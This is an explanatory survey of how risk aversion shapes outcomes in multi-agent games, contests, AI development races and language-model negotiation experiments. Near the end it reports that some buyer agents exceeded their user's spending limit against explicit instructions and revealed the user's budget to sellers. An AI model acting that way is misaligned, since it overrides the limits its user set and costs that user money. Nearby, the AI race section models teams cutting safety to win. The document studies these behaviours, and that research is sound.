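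Qu and colleagues prove two results about such games. The first covers games in which the shared reward depends on the sum of everyone's effort. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target. If the target is 90 units away, each risk-neutral robot pushes with a force of 30 on average and the object stops at 60. A strategically risk-averse robot plans for a partner that pushes less, so it pushes harder. As τ rises, the average force rises from 30 towards 45, which would move the object the full 90 units. The shared reward rises throughout, but once their effort is subtracted, the robots do best at 36 each, and too much caution makes them push harder than that.

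The second result concerns two-player games with a finite number of actions. For any positive δ, once τ exceeds C/δ², the two agents' average effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium, where C depends on the game and on how noisy the agents are. Halving the permitted gap may require four times as much risk aversion. In the simple working game, the lopsided equilibria disappear completely at a finite level of τ.

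This effect requires noise. If a partner were certain to work, the adversary could not change that, and free-riding would be a good reply for even the most cautious agent. But a noisy partner sometimes fails to work, so the adversary can make failure seem more likely, and a cautious agent stops relying on its partner.

The training algorithm, Strategically Risk-averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), has each agent practise with an adversary in place of its real partner. The agent updates its policy to earn more reward, while the adversary updates its own policy to reduce that reward but is penalised for straying from the real partner's current behaviour. Qu and colleagues note that without the penalty, such training tends to be unstable and to produce agents that are far too cautious. They compared SRPO with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent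 simply learns to increase its own reward, and gave both methods the same amount of practice.

In Overcooked, two agents on a small grid carry onions to a pot. Each delivery earns a shared 10 points, picking up an onion earns 1, and an agent loses 0.2 for every step it takes. In all 30 training runs, IPPO produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and let the other do the work. SRPO produced pairs in which both agents worked. These agents scored higher than IPPO's even with their training partners, and they did as well with strangers as with those partners.

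In Tag, two chasers pursue a runner. The cautious SRPO chasers scored slightly lower than IPPO chasers in training, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the game lacking the structure that their first theorem requires. With an unfamiliar partner or runner, however, IPPO's scores fell sharply while SRPO's barely changed.

**Hanabi** is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained together can develop private codes that agents trained separately don't understand. In a reduced four-player version, SRPO's scores held up better than IPPO's when agents played with partners they hadn't trained with.

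In the last experiment, pairs of language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters debated school maths problems for three rounds. A problem counted as solved only if both models finished with the right answer. SRPO did better than IPPO in all six pairings of different models, with the smallest gain from 60.5% to 62.2% and the largest from 71.1% to 84.8%. When the partner was an untrained Llama model, the trained model's accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points. Its accuracy before the debate was about the same under both methods, so the training seems to have changed how it dealt with its partner rather than how well it did maths.

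The language-model results are preliminary. The models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and some scores are odd. After SRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 87% of problems jointly with the 0.5-billion model, but only 73% with the 3-billion model. Perhaps the smallest model readily copies its partner's answer, which raises the joint score when the partner is good.

Most of the unfamiliar partners in these tests were agents trained with SRPO or IPPO, and none were people. The right amount of caution varied by task. Qu and colleagues used τ = 10 in three of the tasks and 0.01 in Hanabi, though in Overcooked SRPO beat IPPO over a wide range of values of τ.

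### Why caution helps there and hurts in the Stag Hunt

The same attitude helps in one game and hurts in the other because the safe action differs between them. In the working game, an agent that works gets 0.6 even if its partner does nothing, so doubt about its partner leads an agent to work. In the Stag Hunt, effort is wasted if the partner does nothing, so the same doubt leads an agent to give up on the joint project.

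The table puts both games on the same scale by dividing the Stag Hunt's payoffs by 80, so that cooperation is worth 1 and the safe job 0.5. It shows how confident an agent must be that its partner will do its part.

| Caution about the partner (τ) | Confidence needed to free-ride in the working game | Confidence needed to cooperate in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
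| 10 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

At τ = 10, an agent in either game relies on its partner only if it is almost certain of that partner, which ends free-riding in the first game and cooperation in the second. Pease and Whitmeyer reach the same conclusion about ordinary risk aversion from a whistleblowing game, in which everyone gains if anyone reports a wrong, but the person who reports it gains less than the others. Reporting is the safer action, so more risk-averse players are willing to report over a wider range of beliefs about what the others will do.

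SRPO's advantage was clearest in Overcooked, which resembles the working game because one agent can deliver onions alone. Qu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that strategic risk aversion would help agents whose effort is useless unless their partner joins in. Those agents would benefit more from assurance that their partner will cooperate than from extra caution.

Caution also works best against free-riding when both agents are cautious. If a strategically risk-averse agent meets a risk-neutral one in the working game, it will probably work while the other rests, so it gets 0.6 and the other gets 1. Qu and colleagues average the scores within each pair in their tests, so this outcome counts as successful teamwork even though the bolder agent gets more.

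## Contests and races: spending, winning and cutting corners

In a contest, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, and neither side gets its spending back. Firms compete this way for patents, contracts and court judgments. Two companies' AI agents would be in a contest if each spent computing time preparing a bid for the same job. The odds were fixed in the conflicts described earlier, but here they depend on what each side spends, so a side's attitude to risk affects how much it spends and how often it wins.

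### The Tullock contest

The standard model of a contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, works like a raffle. If one agent spends x and its rival spends y, the agent wins with probability x/(x + y). An extra dollar raises that probability by about y/(x + y)².

Suppose the prize is $100 and both agents are risk-neutral. Each keeps spending as long as another dollar raises its chance of winning by more than one percentage point. They stop at $25 each, where more spending raises that chance at a rate of 25/50², or one percentage point per dollar. Each then wins half the time and gains $25 on average, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

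In *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, March and Sahm describe two opposing effects of risk aversion. Spending on a contest is a gamble, which gives a cautious agent a reason to spend less (the gambling effect). But spending also makes losing less likely, which is a reason to spend more (the self-protection effect).

Replacing one of the neutral agents with a CARA agent with α = 0.01 shows which effect is larger. If a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to this agent after a loss, it is worth 0.37 units after a win, when the agent is $100 richer. Winning instead of losing is worth 63.2 units. When both agents spend $25, spending another dollar raises the CARA agent's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.632 units. Giving up that dollar reduces its utility by 0.684 units on average, halfway between 0.37 and 1, because it is equally likely to win or lose. The gambling effect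 is larger, so the agent spends less than $25.

If the agent had a 70% chance of winning, it would usually end up with the prize, and a dollar matters less to it then. Spending the extra dollar would lower its utility by 0.56 on average, so it would be worth doing to raise the chance of winning by a percentage point. Self-protection is therefore the larger effect for an agent that is already well ahead.

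The table shows the equilibrium for several pairs. The agent with α = 0.05 is very cautious over these sums, since it values a 50% chance of $100 at less than $14. Where the two agents differ, the cautious one's figure comes first.

| Agents | Spending | Chance of winning | Average gain after spending | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral and neutral | $25 each | 50% each | $25 each | $50 |
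| α = 0.01 and neutral | $22.50, $24.90 | 47%, 53% | $24.90, $27.60 | $47 |
| α = 0.05 and neutral | $3.90, $15.90 | 20%, 80% | $15.90, $64.30 | $20 |
| both α = 0.01 | $23.10 each | 50% each | $26.90 each | $46 |
| both α = 0.05 | $9.90 each | 50% each | $40.10 each | $20 |

Mild caution costs the agent almost nothing here, because what it saves in spending nearly makes up for the prizes it loses. A strongly cautious agent (α = 0.05) gains $9 less on average than a neutral agent would in its place, while its opponent gains $39 more because the opponent wins more often and can spend less. Two very cautious agents both do better than two neutral ones, because each still wins half the time and together they waste $30 less.

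As in bargaining, a CARA agent's disadvantage depends on α times the prize. The agent with α = 0.01 wins 47% of the time when the prize is $100, but only 20% when it is $500. When the prize is $10,000, the agent spends $1 and its risk-neutral opponent spends $99, so the opponent wins 99% of the time for less than 1% of the prize's value.

### When caution reduces spending

*Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) examines whether the more risk-averse side could have the better chance of winning. It finds no single answer for ordinary contests, in which both sides lose what they spend whether or not they win. But when two equally able agents both have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the more risk-averse one spends less and wins less often. *The Contest Winner* (Sahm, 2010) shows that the gap widens as the prize grows.

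CARA agents are also prudent, meaning they would rather face a given gamble when richer than when poorer. Prudence matters because money spent on a contest leaves the agent poorer when the outcome is drawn. *Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) gives an example of a risk-averse agent that isn't prudent. Its utility is −(1 − w)², where its wealth w always stays below 1. Against a neutral opponent it spends a quarter of the prize, as a neutral agent would.

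This agent cares only about the average and the variance of its wealth. The variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the prize, where p is its chance of winning. The variance peaks at p = ½, so a small change in spending there barely affects it, and the agent has no reason to spend less than a risk-neutral one. Sahm proves that, over a wide range of contests, a more risk-averse agent spends less if it is also more prudent in a suitable sense. The √x agent is also prudent. Most laboratory studies find that more risk-averse people spend less.

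With more than two contestants, a cautious agent may not compete at all. Suppose three neutral agents are already competing for the $100. Together they spend $66.67, so a newcomer's first dollar buys a 1.5% chance of winning. That chance is worth 0.95 units to the agent with α = 0.01, but spending the dollar costs it 1 unit because it will almost certainly lose, so it stays out. The agent with α = 0.05 stays out against just two neutral rivals.

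Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, prove the general versions of these results. If all contestants are prudent and none has more than an even chance of winning, they spend less in total than neutral contestants would. In a very large contest for a $100 prize, total spending approaches $63 among agents with α = 0.01, compared with $100 among neutral agents. But if a large contest contains both cautious and neutral agents, and a dollar buys everyone the same chance, the cautious agents drop out and total spending again approaches $100. A few cautious agents therefore do little to reduce waste in a crowded contest.

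### Contests that favour the cautious

Skaperdas and Gan found that under limited liability, the more risk-averse side always has the better chance of winning. Cornes and Hartley explain that a loser's payoff then doesn't depend on what it spent. For example, if only the winner has to pay its costs, as when a lawyer's fee is due only if the client wins, a loser ends up with nothing however much it promised to pay. Promising more appeals to a cautious agent because it raises the chance of winning and reduces only what the agent keeps if it wins.

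In the $100 contest with this rule, two neutral agents would each promise $33.33. If a CARA agent with α = 0.01 replaces one of them, it promises about $39 and wins 53% of the time, while the neutral agent promises about $35. The cautious agent gains slightly more on average than the neutral one ($32 against $31), though both gain less than two neutral agents would. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) reports the same reversal in contests between identical agents, where greater risk aversion raises spending if only the winner pays. Its main example is a young golfer whose sponsor covers the expenses and takes a share of any prize money.

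A company can therefore change how hard its cautious agent competes without changing the agent's attitude to risk. The agent will hold back if it pays for computing time out of its own budget, but it will compete harder than a risk-neutral agent if the company charges it only when it wins. Skaperdas and Gan also found that risk aversion makes no difference when the two sides share the prize in proportion to their efforts, because neither side is gambling.

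Another exception is the all-pay auction, in which both sides pay and the higher spender always wins. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival would spend slightly more, so both randomise. Ireland (2004), in *Risk Aversion and Aggression in Tournaments*, shows that the more risk-averse player is more aggressive. If the agent with α = 0.01 competes with a neutral agent for $100, the cautious agent spends $50 on average and wins 58% of the time, while the neutral agent spends $42 on average. As in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the neutral agent has to hold back to keep the cautious one willing to randomise.

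The result again requires each side to know the other's attitude to risk, and it changes with the number of players. In *Heterogeneous risk/loss aversion in complete information all-pay auctions*, Chen, Ong and Segev (2017) prove that the more risk-averse players either spend more than the others and win more often, or drop out. Ireland finds that when there are many players of both kinds, the cautious ones drop out.

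Ireland also studied a series of auctions between the same two players, who, like the √x agent, both become less risk-averse as they get richer. A player that wins early becomes bolder, and its opponent then has to spend more aggressively, so their win counts tend to even out. This wouldn't happen between two CARA agents, whose choices don't depend on their wealth.

### Can boldness make up for less ability?

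People often use contests to pick the most able candidate for, say, a promotion. If contestants also differ in their attitude to risk, the winner may just be the boldest. March and Sahm model ability as the number of raffle tickets that each dollar buys.

Suppose a cautious agent gets two tickets per dollar and its neutral opponent gets one. If both were neutral, the first agent would win two thirds of the time. With α = 0.01 and a $100 prize, it wins 69% of the time, because it is far enough ahead that self-protection is the larger effect and caution makes it spend more. With α = 0.05, it wins only 40% of the time, and its less able opponent becomes the favourite.

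March and Sahm prove that the abler agent is the favourite whatever the prize if the ratio of its ability to its opponent's is at least as large as the ratio of their risk aversions. Otherwise the less able agent becomes the favourite once the prize is large enough. If the agent with α = 0.01 has twice the ability of its risk-neutral opponent, it is the favourite only for prizes up to about $383. Its chance of winning peaks at a prize of around $120, so an organiser who wants the abler agent to win should limit the prize.

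They tested these predictions on 192 students in Munich. Each student first made ten choices between a sure 180 points and a chance of winning 400 points, with the chance rising from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral student would take the sure amount four times, and the students took it about five times on average. The students then played 30 contests against randomly chosen opponents, with 600 points to spend in each. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 contests and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last ten. In half of the sessions, one member of each pair got two tickets per point and the other got one. Before each contest, each student saw how often the other had taken the sure amount.

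Both ability and boldness helped students win, but ability had the larger effect. With the small prize, the bolder student's chance of winning was 24 percentage points higher than in an equal contest if that student was abler, and 21 points lower if less able. With the large prize, the difference was about 26 points in either direction. When the bolder student was less able, a greater difference in risk aversion improved that student's chances but never made them the favourite on average. Raising the prize to 1,000 points changed those chances by at most about four percentage points, which was not significant.

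March and Sahm suggest that an even larger prize might have made the bolder students favourites. But by their own CARA formula, €10 should have been enough to make a less able, risk-neutral student the favourite against anyone who had taken the sure amount seven times. The students therefore seem to have been less cautious in a €10 contest than their choices over a €4 lottery implied. This better fits agents like the √x agent, for which March and Sahm's simulations show much weaker effects.

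One of their less obvious predictions held up better. When the prize was small, students who were both bolder and abler than their opponents won more often if they were slightly more risk-averse, as the theory predicts for an agent with a large advantage. However, this seems to have been mainly because their opponents spent less.

### Choosing a riskier method

An agent can often choose its method as well as its spending. Suppose a client will give a $100 contract to whichever of two agents delivers the better solution. The leading agent's solution reliably scores 100. The trailing agent can use a steady method that always scores 90 or an erratic one that averages 80, with a standard deviation of 30. It always loses with the steady method, but if the erratic method's scores follow a bell curve, that method wins about a quarter of the time.

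The trailing agent benefits from more variable results because losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by 10. The leader prefers to keep its own results predictable. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, credit this observation to a 1986 paper by Bronars.

As in the bargaining experiments with lottery tickets, the agent's attitude to risk makes no difference, because the agent can only win the prize or get nothing. The √x agent and the x² agent would both choose the erratic method. Risk aversion would matter only if a bad failure did the agent more harm than the loss of the contract, for example by damaging its reputation. Making AI agents cautious about resources therefore won't stop them from taking big risks in winner-take-all competitions, and an observer could easily mistake a cautious agent that has fallen behind for a bold one.

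Contestants may prefer more variable output even when neither is behind. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), two agents choose how hard to work and how variable their output is, and the higher output wins. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto explain that when luck largely decides the winner, extra effort does little to improve an agent's chances, so both can work less. *Grind or Gamble* points out that this is particularly bad for the organiser, who presumably wants high, reliable output.

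Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the agent with the most moderate output instead of the highest. This can sustain an equilibrium with low risk and high effort. Overconfidence can also lower risk and raise effort. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model, two equally able agents that each believe they are well ahead both choose the less variable method, as a real leader would. They may also work harder than agents with accurate beliefs, because effort affects the result more when luck plays a smaller part.

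### Races to build AI

In the contests described so far, a contestant that took a risk and failed harmed only itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI in which one team's failure is a disaster for everyone.

Each team has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can win by skimping on safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

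Suppose the winner gets $100 if all goes well, the other team gets $25, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. For risk-neutral teams, this is an enmity of 0.75. One team leads by 0.3 in capability, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − 0.3. A risk-neutral follower compares a chance of almost s − 0.3 of getting $100 if it overtakes with a chance s of getting $25 if it stays behind. Overtaking is better if s − 0.3 is more than s/4, which happens when s is above 0.40, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can't choose a safety level higher than 0.40.

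Armstrong and colleagues measure outcomes in utility, so a team's enmity depends partly on its attitude to risk. A risk-averse team behaves as if it had less enmity, because a rival's safe victory falls between winning and disaster. To the √x agent, $25 is worth half as much as $100, which makes its enmity 0.5. It overtakes only if s − 0.3 is more than s/2, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.60. The table shows the safest equilibrium for each kind of follower.

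| Follower | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's average gain | Follower's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.60 | 40% | $60 | $15 |
| neutral | 0.40 | 60% | $40 | $10 |
| x² | 0.32 | 68% | $32 | $8 |

A cautious team's response to a bold rival depends on whether it is ahead. If it is behind, it doesn't try to overtake, so the bold leader can be safer. Both teams gain, unlike in Chicken, where only the bolder agent benefits from the other's caution. If the cautious team is ahead, it has to cut safety to 0.40 like any other leader to stop the bold follower from overtaking, so its caution does not change the chance of disaster.

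A cautious leader might do better to let the follower win. If its lead is only 0.1, racing reduces its safety to 0.13. If the leader kept its safety at 1, the neutral follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.9, which both teams would prefer. But the leader has no way to commit to losing. Once the follower has settled on that level, the leader can win by cutting its safety very slightly.

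When a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, its attitude to risk stops mattering, because only two outcomes are left, as in the winner-take-all contract. Every follower, cautious or bold, then forces the leader's safety down to 0.3, the size of the leader's lead. Caution can therefore help only after enmity has been reduced.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity and more teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. One bold team among several can also cancel the benefit of the others' caution. In the example with a cautious follower 0.3 behind, a neutral third team 0.4 behind the leader would lower the leader's safety from 0.60 to 0.53. More surprisingly, they found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

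Later models changed some of these assumptions. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treat the race as a contest in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. Naudé and Dimitri expect the number of serious competitors to stay small because only the most competitive teams take part. That would reduce the danger from crowding, but if cautious teams drop out first, as they do in large Tullock contests, the remaining teams would be the boldest.

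*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, models a race of many rounds in which a team that skips precautions moves faster but risks an accident that wipes out its own gains. A cautious team therefore has a direct reason to be safe, whatever its rivals do. In a short race, however, the teams that ignore safety win, which harms society. Han and colleagues also find that in a long race, under some conditions, teams are too careful and society would benefit if they took more risks.

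## What happens when cautious and bold language-model agents are paired

In theory, a cautious agent usually gets the smaller share when it bargains with a bolder one. A direct test on language models would pair agents that differ only in their attitude to risk, measure that attitude separately, and give the agents a sum to divide. Each experiment so far lacks at least one of these features. The closest gave 800 agents different risk personas and paired them, but each pair had to agree on how much risk to take together, not how to split a sum.

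### The foraging task

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game that 764 people had already played. The player picks one of nine locations in a line that leads towards a predator. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. If the predator attacks, the player loses 10 points instead. Attacks are more likely at higher-numbered locations, but players have to learn the odds from experience. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

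Each agent plays 120 trials alone and then 60 with one partner. In a paired trial, it predicts its partner's choice and then chooses privately. Both agents go to the midpoint of the two choices, rounded up, so choices of 3 and 6 put them at location 5. Both get the same result, and each sees what the other chose. Each then states how much of the credit or blame it deserves. Every prompt includes a table of all the agent's earlier trials.

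All the agents ran on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and differed only in a persona prompt, which made 200 of them "averse", 200 "neutral" and 400 "risky". To measure each persona's attitude to risk, Okada and colleagues fitted an exponent θ to the solo choices of a separate batch of agents. A gain of x points counts as x^θ and the 10-point loss as 10^θ, so θ is 1 for a risk-neutral agent and lower for a risk-averse one. A gain of 49 points counts 4.9 times as much as the loss to a risk-neutral agent, 1.7 times as much to the averse persona (θ = 0.33), 3.0 times to the neutral one (0.70) and about 9 times to the risky one (1.40). People averaged 0.74, so the "neutral" agents were about as risk-averse as a typical person.

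Agents with the averse persona are told that "the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff", which describes risk neutrality rather than caution. Their caution may therefore be partly a failure to find the location that pays best. They had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and when alone they earned only about half as many points as the risky agents. The researchers had also tried two openly cautious personas, but agents with those personas stayed at location 1 in every trial.

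### What happened in the pairs

The table shows the average location, how often the predator caught the agents, and what each agent earned per trial. The solo figures come from the second half of the solo trials.

| Agents | Location | Caught | Points for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| averse, alone | 3.1 | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| neutral, alone | 4.5 | 26.6% | 12.1 |
| risky, alone | 7.2 | 58.1% | 14.7 |
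| averse and neutral | 4.3 | 25.5% | 11.5 |
| averse and risky | 5.9 | 41.7% | 15.9 |
| neutral and risky | 6.0 | 43.7% | 15.8 |
| risky and risky | 7.1 | 56.0% | 15.7 |

Averse agents earned twice as much with a risky partner as they had alone, but the predator caught them almost three times as often. The risky partners gained about a point per trial. They earned as much with an averse partner as with another risky one, and the predator caught them 14 fewer times per 100 trials when the partner was averse. A company that owned the risky agent would therefore have good reason to prefer an averse partner for it.

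Whether the averse agents benefited depends on why they were cautious. If θ = 0.33 reflects a real preference, they did worse with a risky partner, because a typical trial was then worth about 1.0 to them by that measure, compared with about 1.5 alone. By the same calculation, the risky agents were also worse off, since each side ended up far from the location it had preferred. But if the averse agents were trying to earn the highest average payoff, as they were prompted to do, and were misjudging the odds, then working with a risky partner corrected their mistake.

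On average, both agents in a pair moved towards each other, as people do. Across all pairings, the more cautious agent moved 0.67 of a location towards its partner and the bolder one moved 0.36. In human pairs, the bolder person moved further, by 0.54 of a location compared with 0.34 for the cautious person.

Self-interest alone would not produce this convergence. Suppose a cautious agent wants to forage at location 3 and expects its partner to choose 7. If it chooses 3, both end up at 5, so it should choose 1 to bring them back to 4. A partner that wants location 7 should then choose 9. Two self-interested agents would therefore choose 1 and 9 and forage at 5. The averse–risky pairs actually foraged at 5.9, about two thirds of the way from the averse agent's solo location to the risky agent's. Rounding up accounts for about 0.2 of the 5.9.

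People also adjusted to each other from trial to trial more than the agents did. A person who had chosen three locations further forward than their partner tended to step back by about 1.1 on the next trial, while an agent in the same position stepped back by about 0.2. People gave some ground when their partner had just done so, but Okada and colleagues detected no such response among the agents. A bold agent in these pairs therefore had little to gain by making a concession to get one in return.

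### What the pairings leave uncertain

The cautious side's larger concessions come from the pairings that include an averse agent. In the neutral–risky pairs, the average of the two agents' choices hardly changed, from 5.80 alone to 5.76 together, so the two sides gave way about equally. In both pairings with an averse agent, the average rose by more than 0.4, so the averse agent moved forward about 0.8 or 0.9 of a location further than its partner moved back.

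This could be deference to a bolder partner, or it could be learning. Averse agents had rarely tried the middle locations on their own. Once their partners took them there, they saw that these locations earned points. An agent told to seek the highest average payoff would then move forward regardless of its partner.

The experiment didn't pair averse agents with each other, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from having a bold partner. If two averse agents also crept forward together, practice and the rounding rule could explain part of the movement. Pairing does seem to have some effect of its own, because two risky agents earned a point more per trial together than they had alone.

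The wording of the payoffs creates another uncertainty. The game doubled each reward and loss and split it equally, so each agent's stake at a location was unchanged. But in the prompt, the reward is "doubled for the pair" and each agent loses 10 points in an attack. An agent could take this to mean that the reward had doubled and the loss hadn't, which would make every location further forward look better. This probably didn't affect agents in general, because when Okada and colleagues paired 100 agents without a persona, their average choice fell slightly, from 4.26 to 4.01. The wording could still have affected the averse agents in particular, since their persona included an instruction to weigh gains against losses.

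Because both agents always received the same number of points, a bold agent could raise the joint risk but couldn't take a larger share. The study therefore doesn't test the bargaining prediction. It also used only one model, which is much older than the leading models of late 2026. The comparison with people is imperfect because the averse–risky pairs started an average of four locations apart, while human partners started an average of 1.7 apart.

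The agents' own accounts are a poor guide to who was responsible for a loss. The agents split credit and blame equally in 74% of trials. After an attack, people who had made the safer choice accepted 30% of the blame on average, while agents in that position accepted 43%. Agents that had made the riskier choice claimed 66% of the credit for successes but accepted 57% of the blame for losses.

### Aggressive offers that often fail

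Negotiation experiments give agents something to divide but rarely measure their attitudes to risk. In Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours, so two players could often both gain from a trade. Each player made three proposals, which the other two could accept or refuse.

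The researchers compared 216 people with language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and with Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values and update those estimates after each acceptance or refusal. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69%, and Gemini between 42% and 45%.

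Only the Bayesian agents have a known attitude to risk, because it is written into their program. They make the proposal with the highest expected gain, so they are risk-neutral, and their aggressive offers don't show a taste for risk. Aggressive offers also suited the setting, because Bayesian agents accept any trade that benefits them and a proposer who is refused loses only a turn. People, by contrast, might refuse a profitable trade because it seemed unfair.

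The language models made generous proposals, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. Qian and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible cause, alongside training on cooperative dialogue and a dislike of unequal outcomes. They inferred risk aversion from the models' style and didn't measure it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models also proposed trades that would have left them worse off, and no degree of risk aversion makes a certain loss attractive.

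Each group contained only one kind of player. The results therefore show that a group of aggressive proposers can create more total value than a group of generous ones, but they don't show what a Bayesian agent would have gained from playing with GPT-4o.

Firm openings also go with higher payouts among newer models. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The correlation between how much an agent claimed in its opening offer and its payout was 0.39 for the median model. Conceding in smaller steps was more weakly correlated with payout, at 0.18. These are again measures of style, and because both sides ran on the same model, the study did not test a cautious model against a bold one.

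### Uneven matches

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle with each other over an item worth 40 units to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer. In another game, two models negotiated how to divide a sum through repeated offers, and neither got anything if the talks failed. When Gemini made the proposals, it kept 83 units on average against GPT-4.1 mini. The standard version of that game has 100 units to divide.

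These results resemble the bargaining prediction, with GPT-4.1 mini behaving like the cautious agent. But Ríos and colleagues didn't measure any model's attitude to risk, and Claude's results fit the prediction poorly. An agent that fears a breakdown should concede too much whether it is buying or selling, but Claude's difficulty as a buyer seems to have come from something about that role. The seller always spoke first in these games, so the buyer had to respond to the seller's price.

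In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied nine models as buyers and sellers of real products, from electronics to houses. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 received in the same position. Weaker buyers lost less, paying DeepSeek-R1 only 1% to 2% more. The experiment didn't measure risk attitudes, but it recorded how often each model failed to sell. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin on completed sales, but it lost so many deals that it made less total profit than more flexible sellers. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed more deals on thin margins.

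A seller that risks losing deals for a better price may look bolder than one that settles for a thin margin, but a risk-neutral seller would choose whichever price gave the highest average profit. GPT-4o-mini earned less than that. We can't tell from the deal rates alone whether it was risk-seeking or misjudged what buyers would accept.

Some of the costliest behaviour was unrelated to boldness or caution. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's spending limit in almost 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, although the prompt told them to reject deals above the limit. When buyers had a budget 20% above the retail price, several models paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget. These agents accepted a sure loss for their users, as the chip traders had.

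Buyers with larger budgets also settled earlier. Average discounts varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels, and buyers got the smallest discounts when they had the most to spend. The agents may have treated the budget as what the product was worth to the user, which could lead them to settle earlier without being more cautious. Suppose a product costs the seller $80 and the buyer's budget is $100. Two risk-neutral agents that split the difference would agree on $90. If the budget rises to $120, they would agree on $100, though neither agent's attitude to risk has changed. Part of the pattern may also arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount.

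### Knowing the other side without using it

A bolder agent can demand a larger share from a cautious opponent only if it recognises the caution. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models can use what they know about the other side. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each deal for each agent from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal).

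When neither side was told the other's priorities, buyers scored 0.65 on average and sellers 0.45. Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score to 0.72, lowered the seller's to 0.40, and increased the share of failed talks from 13% to 22%. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the buyers' priorities, but they tended to concede on them without asking for enough in return. For example, when a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, it got almost the same final price as when the buyer gave way.

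Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making agents name something to ask for whenever they offered a concession. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. So a language model that correctly identified its opponent as risk-averse might still fail to demand more. This is an extrapolation because the agents learned about preferences over cars, and the experiment didn't measure or reveal anyone's attitude to risk.

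### Chicken, the Stag Hunt and crisis games

Researchers also use Chicken to compare language models. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats the game as a measure of a model's willingness to escalate or concede. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) adds a version in which the collision does more damage, to test whether higher stakes affect risk-taking.

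A model may dare in Chicken because it is bold or because it expects the other agent to yield, so its choice alone doesn't reveal its attitude to risk. Making collisions worse doesn't solve this, because even a risk-neutral agent would then yield more readily. If a collision in the earlier booking example cost each agent $40, a risk-neutral agent's threshold for yielding would fall from 60% to 33%.

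The same problem affects experiments that assign risk attitudes. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the sentence "You are risk averse" to a Stag Hunt prompt and has the model make 15 decisions. The risk index is the number of hare choices minus the number of stag choices, divided by 15. A model that chooses the hare ten times scores 0.33, above the 0.2 that the researchers treat as a clear lean towards caution. But a risk-neutral model that doubted its partner could score the same. Okada and colleagues' method would help, since their agents had to predict the partner's choice before making their own.

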